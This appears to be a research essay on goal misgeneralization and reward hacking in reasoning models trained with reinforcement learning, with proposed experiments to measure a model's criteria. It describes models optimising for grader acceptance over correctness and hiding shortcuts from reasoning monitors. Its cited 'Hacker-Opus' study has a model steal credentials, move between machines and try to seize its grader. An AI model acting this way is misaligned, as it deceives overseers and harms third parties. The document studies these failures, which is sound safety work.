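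A model can start a routine when it shouldn't. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the model asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". Its behavior fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, although the instructions told it to answer once it knew every value. This involved no reinforcement learning, so a model can misgeneralize a routine it has only copied, which the stricter test counts as a habit. Failing to start a routine when it is needed would be more serious in a reasoning model, for example if it checked its arithmetic on exam questions but not when a nurse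 casually asked about a dose.

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld is an example of stopping too late. An agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved correctly.

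Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a game that rewards opening chests, each of which takes one key. An agent trained where keys were scarce was then tested where they were plentiful. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Checking helps a model reach a correct answer roughly as keys help the agent open chests. A model might come to value checking for its own sake, which would waste tokens but do little other harm. Stopping too early is more worrying, because a model that stops once an answer looks acceptable will present wrong answers as finished.

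### A check for "would the grader accept this?"

Suppose a model learns to write programs by proposing one, checking it, and going back to try again if the check fails. During training, a grader runs tests that no faulty program passes. The model could check whether the program is correct or whether the grader would accept it. Both checks would approve the same programs and earn the same reward, so the reward would not favor either one.

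Suppose that after the model is trained, a user asks it for a program and supplies a few weak tests. Of the model's attempts, 10% are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the tests, and 70% fail them. Assume also that attempts are independent and that each check works perfectly by its own standard. The table shows the chance of each outcome by the number of attempts the model makes before giving up.

| Maximum attempts | Checks correctness: correct program | Checks acceptance: correct program | Checks acceptance: wrong program that passes |
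|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% | 44% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 65% |

Amplifying backtracking makes the model's criterion for checking its work matter more. More backtracking helps a great deal if the model checks whether its program is correct, but the same increase more than triples the chance of a wrong program that looks right if the model checks whether the program will be accepted. The model's skills and way of backtracking are the same in both cases.

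Training is no longer neutral if the grader accepts some invalid solutions. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but in 2 of 16 samples it recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Those two samples each get an advantage of √(14/2), or about +2.65, under GRPO, and the others get −0.38. Training then favors the acceptance check. This is reward misspecification, but it can lead to misgeneralization when the model applies that check to tasks where nobody would have rewarded it.

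Real traces do contain reasoning about graders. In one that OpenAI published on its alignment blog, a model facing an impossible coding task considers whether there might be hidden tests. In another, where the instructions forbid the use of code, the model considers whether anyone would know, notes that its tool calls are visible, and decides to obey. As long as someone is watching, a model that only avoids getting caught behaves the same as one that follows the rules. Such a trace doesn't prove that the decision depended on the thought of being seen, since a model can write reasons that have no effect on what it does.

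### The argument that amplification lowers the risk

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens routines that a model already had, there is a reasonable argument that goal misgeneralization becomes less dangerous:

1. The routines come from a human repertoire, so people can anticipate how they go wrong.
2. The model carries them out in readable text, so overseers can see what its checks test for.
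3. Reward changes mainly how often and when the model uses the routines, and adds little that is new.
4. A wrong goal would therefore be one that people recognize, and they could probably catch it before it did much harm.

With enough samples from the base model, developers could list the likely wrong criteria before reinforcement learning begins and watch for them during training. They couldn't do this for a procedure that training builds up in stages, such as the shortcuts in the rewriting language.

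*The persona selection model*, an essay Anthropic published in 2026, extends the amplification view from routines to whole characters. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant, making characters who would have given that response more probable and others less so. One can then predict what the system will do by asking what such a character would do. If this is right, a model's criterion comes as part of a character, and people have a lot of practice judging characters.

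### Whether a human repertoire is a safe one

Base models also learn from human text about students who guess what the examiner wants to read and programmers who add a special case to make a failing test pass. Outcome reward will strengthen these methods wherever they increase the reward. The human origin of a routine narrows the range of wrong goals a model is likely to learn, but many of the remaining goals are still bad.

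The evidence collected in *The persona selection model* supports this objection as much as it supports the original argument. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks led it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The essay explains this as an inference about what kind of person would slip security holes into someone's code. One possibility is a malicious person, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. In another case, a model trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the evil one from the first film when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set.

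Changing the training prompts can prevent the effect, a technique developers call inoculation prompting. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, a model that learns the same code doesn't become broadly misaligned, because writing it is now a sign of following instructions. Models trained with and without the explicit request learn the same code, so counting how often they write it couldn't tell them apart.

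These experiments show that training can amplify an unwanted character far beyond the training tasks, but they don't show a wrong goal in the stricter sense. A model that says it wants to take over the world hasn't taken any step toward doing so, and sarcasm, another possible explanation the essay lists, would produce many of the same sentences. Some of the related results are plainly habits. For instance, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying that the United States has 38 states. The insecure-code experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of reward.

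The essay doesn't settle whether the selected character accounts for everything the system does. On one view it describes, the network merely runs the character, much as an operating system runs a program. On the opposite view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. Judging the character would then reveal little about the criterion that matters. The essay also accepts that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling tools, so it doesn't support the claim that reward adds nothing.

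### Whether the trace stays readable

Training can make a wrong criterion harder to see in the trace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts (ways of exploiting the grading) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

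Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that grading the thoughts caused the decline in mentions.

If those features track the real number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. Someone who relied on the model's words alone would have concluded that it had become much more honest.

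Because GRPO compares samples with each other, this can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose two samples take the same shortcut and pass the same tests, but only one mentions it. If the grading penalizes mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning, that sample gets a lower reward, and training favors the sample that doesn't mention it. The result is therefore evidence that the model learned a wrong habit of not mentioning shortcuts. It would be evidence of a wrong goal if the model also hid its shortcuts in new ways, for instance by disguising its code when a monitor started checking the code instead of the reasoning.

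Anthropic has also repeatedly trained against written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such incidents hide how models behave in training and tests. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the reasoning trace.) It adds that developers who use an affected model's traces to start off a new model could pass on some of the concealment. The new base model would then have that habit before its reinforcement learning began, and amplification could strengthen it like any other.

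Some reasoning may not pass through text at all. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, which lets OpenAI's Astra model work partly outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. Backtracking can happen this way too, since the Huginn model that Cui and Ye studied revised its answers by looping through its layers. Whether a routine stays readable therefore depends on how developers build and train the model, even if people once wrote that routine down.

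### How much reward adds

Even if every routine came from pretraining, outcome reward trains what triggers each one, and a model can learn a wrong goal through those triggers alone. For example, it could check its work in sound, human ways but only when a grader might look, and its trace would contain no unfamiliar routines. Other results already give reason not to trust the triggers. Zero-RL made Olmo 3 more likely to write "wait" after correct steps as well as after errors, and in the chess experiments, reinforcement learning often strengthened a wrong move on hard puzzles.

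The size of a change also doesn't reliably predict its effect on a model's goal. In CoinRun, 2% of the levels largely determined whether the agent went for the coin or ran past it. A trained model that matches its base model on 98% of tokens could still have acquired a different criterion.

Studies of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, give the most direct evidence on how much reward can add. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on the company's real production coding environments. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models became strongly and consistently misaligned well beyond those tasks. But the team also fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents written to give a model particular knowledge or beliefs.

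*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used only reinforcement learning and got a much milder result. Its model learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments. The model's behavior hardly changed otherwise, except that it sought success where success was fairly easy to get. The documents may explain the difference, since the model could have learned from them what sort of character cheats. That would fit the persona account, but the two studies also used different models and environments. The broad misbehavior in Anthropic's experiment goes beyond a habit of cheating on tests, but it is harder to say whether it amounts to one wrong goal or a generally worse character. The later, RL-only study shows a narrow tendency that is somewhat more flexible than a habit.

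A larger experiment found clearer signs of a goal. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model they call Hacker-Opus, using large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable. They tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks, some modeled on real incidents. In one, it attacked the system that supplies software packages, stole credentials, moved from machine to machine, and tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and take over the grader. In another, it attacked outside infrastructure that it had described as real. Its reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack.

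This meets the stricter test for a wrong goal, because the model kept finding new ways to reach the same end in settings unlike those where it had learned to cheat. The goal seems limited, however. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehavior would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode.

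The flawed environments had rewarded cheating, so the experiment isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralization. The attacks did generalize, from exploiting a weak test to breaking into a third party's systems. The experiment also doesn't settle whether reward created the criterion or amplified it. The starting checkpoint never attacked anything in the tests, but it could still have reasoned about graders at a low rate, which would be enough for amplification. Either way, training turned a model that made no attacks into one that did, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that reward adds little of importance.

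### Why amplified routines could be more dangerous

A wrong goal is most harmful when the skills that serve it work everywhere. Langosco and colleagues' precondition that the skills be robust usually takes a lot of varied training to meet, but a base model that can already check its work, backtrack and set subgoals in many subjects meets it before reinforcement learning starts. Outcome reward may then cover only mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. In that case, a model with broad skills gets only narrow evidence about the intended goal, as in CoinRun, where the levels varied but the coin was always in the same place.

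Amplified routines are reassuringly familiar, but they are also general, so they can be effective even when a model uses them to pursue a wrong criterion. Subgoal setting and backtracking, for example, are useful for breaking into a server, as Hacker-Opus demonstrated. A procedure that training built from nothing for one kind of problem would more likely break down elsewhere, as the shortcuts in the Boolean circuits would if applied to the same break-in.

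This argument holds only if the wrong criterion transfers with the routine, which doesn't always happen. The model in the RL-only study kept its general skills, but its tendency to cheat spread very little. A base model may also have learned good criteria already. People usually check a calculation to find out whether it is right, so a model that learned checking from them has seen many examples of the intended criterion. An agent trained from scratch on CoinRun had no such examples of people trying to get the coin.

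### Whether origin matters at all

On another view, the risk depends only on the criterion by which the trained model selects what to do, so the origin of a routine makes little difference. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of a model's abilities and behavior, without reference to where the model got them. Two networks with identical weights behave identically whatever their histories. In the programming example, the damage depended on the acceptance check and the number of attempts, and would have been the same if reinforcement learning had produced both from scratch.

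Inoculation prompting gives this view some support. If training on the same code causes broad misalignment under one prompt but not another, then what the model copied matters less than what it inferred from the examples about why someone would write such code. But origin still matters, because that inference depends on what the model learned in pretraining about people who write insecure code. A network without that background would have no basis for associating bad code with malice, or for dropping the association when instructed to write bad code.

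A behavior's origin is therefore best treated as evidence about the model's criterion. An origin in human text makes criteria such as being right, pleasing an examiner or appearing competent likely, and stranger ones less likely. The strength of this evidence depends on how much reward has since changed the model and whether the reward could distinguish between those criteria. Outcome reward is poor at distinguishing being right from pleasing an examiner, and both are human criteria.

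### Predictions and measurements

The three views lead to different expectations about trained models.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification lowers the risk | Wrong goals in a trained model also appear in large samples from its base model, and its traces reveal them | Competent pursuit of a goal that appears in neither |
| Amplification raises the risk | Models with general human routines carry a wrong criterion into more kinds of unfamiliar task | A wrong criterion that spreads no further in them than in models whose procedures training built |
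| Only the criterion matters | Models with the same criterion go wrong equally often, whatever the origin of their routines | A difference that remains after researchers have matched the criterion |

The last prediction is true by definition if "criterion" covers everything that determines a model's choices. To make it testable, researchers would have to measure the criterion on one set of tasks and use it to predict behavior on another.

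An experiment modeled on CoinRun could separate the views. Researchers would make two versions of one small base model, one fine-tuned on human examples of checking and backtracking and one that develops its own procedures during reinforcement learning. Both would train on programming problems, of which 0%, 2% or 10% would have misleading visible tests that a wrong program could pass without earning a reward. Once both versions solved the same number of ordinary problems, the researchers would give them problems with weak tests and count how often each submitted a wrong program that passed. They would repeat the count on tasks unlike programming, such as checking proofs. If human routines lower the risk, the fine-tuned version should need fewer training problems with misleading tests to avoid these errors. If the routines raise the risk, its errors should spread to more of the new tasks.

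The experiment still needs a way to identify what a check tests for. OpenAI has developed one for reward-seeking, which uses synthetic documents to change what a model believes the grader rewards and then looks for a change in its behavior. Changing one such belief isn't enough to identify the motive. If the documents claim that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and the model starts to use them, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have concluded that the user would like them. A better test would pair a user who clearly wants ordinary loops with a grader that rewards comprehensions, then swap their preferences. A model that follows the grader's preference both times is seeking reward. Running the test on the base model and on checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning would show when the criterion appeared.

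Researchers can also look for evidence in the model's activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies activation patterns that control a model's character traits. If reinforcement learning amplified a character that included the wrong criterion, it should have shifted the model's activations along one of these patterns, and the base model should already contain that pattern. If training built the criterion separately, these patterns might be unchanged.

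However, inferring the criterion from a single component could be misleading. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, while the agent kept running through the wall whenever it could. A reasoning model's check could likewise represent correctness while its trigger responds to something else. Researchers would need to change the check and the trigger separately and observe how the model then behaves.

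Long tasks make all of these measurements harder. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research says he thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and aren't covertly working toward a lasting goal. But Schoen warns that a model with a lasting goal could behave in exactly the same way, and expects this ambiguity to become the central problem as companies train models on much longer tasks. To tell the two apart, a test would have to let the model advance a lasting goal by giving up reward now, without the model recognizing that it is being tested.
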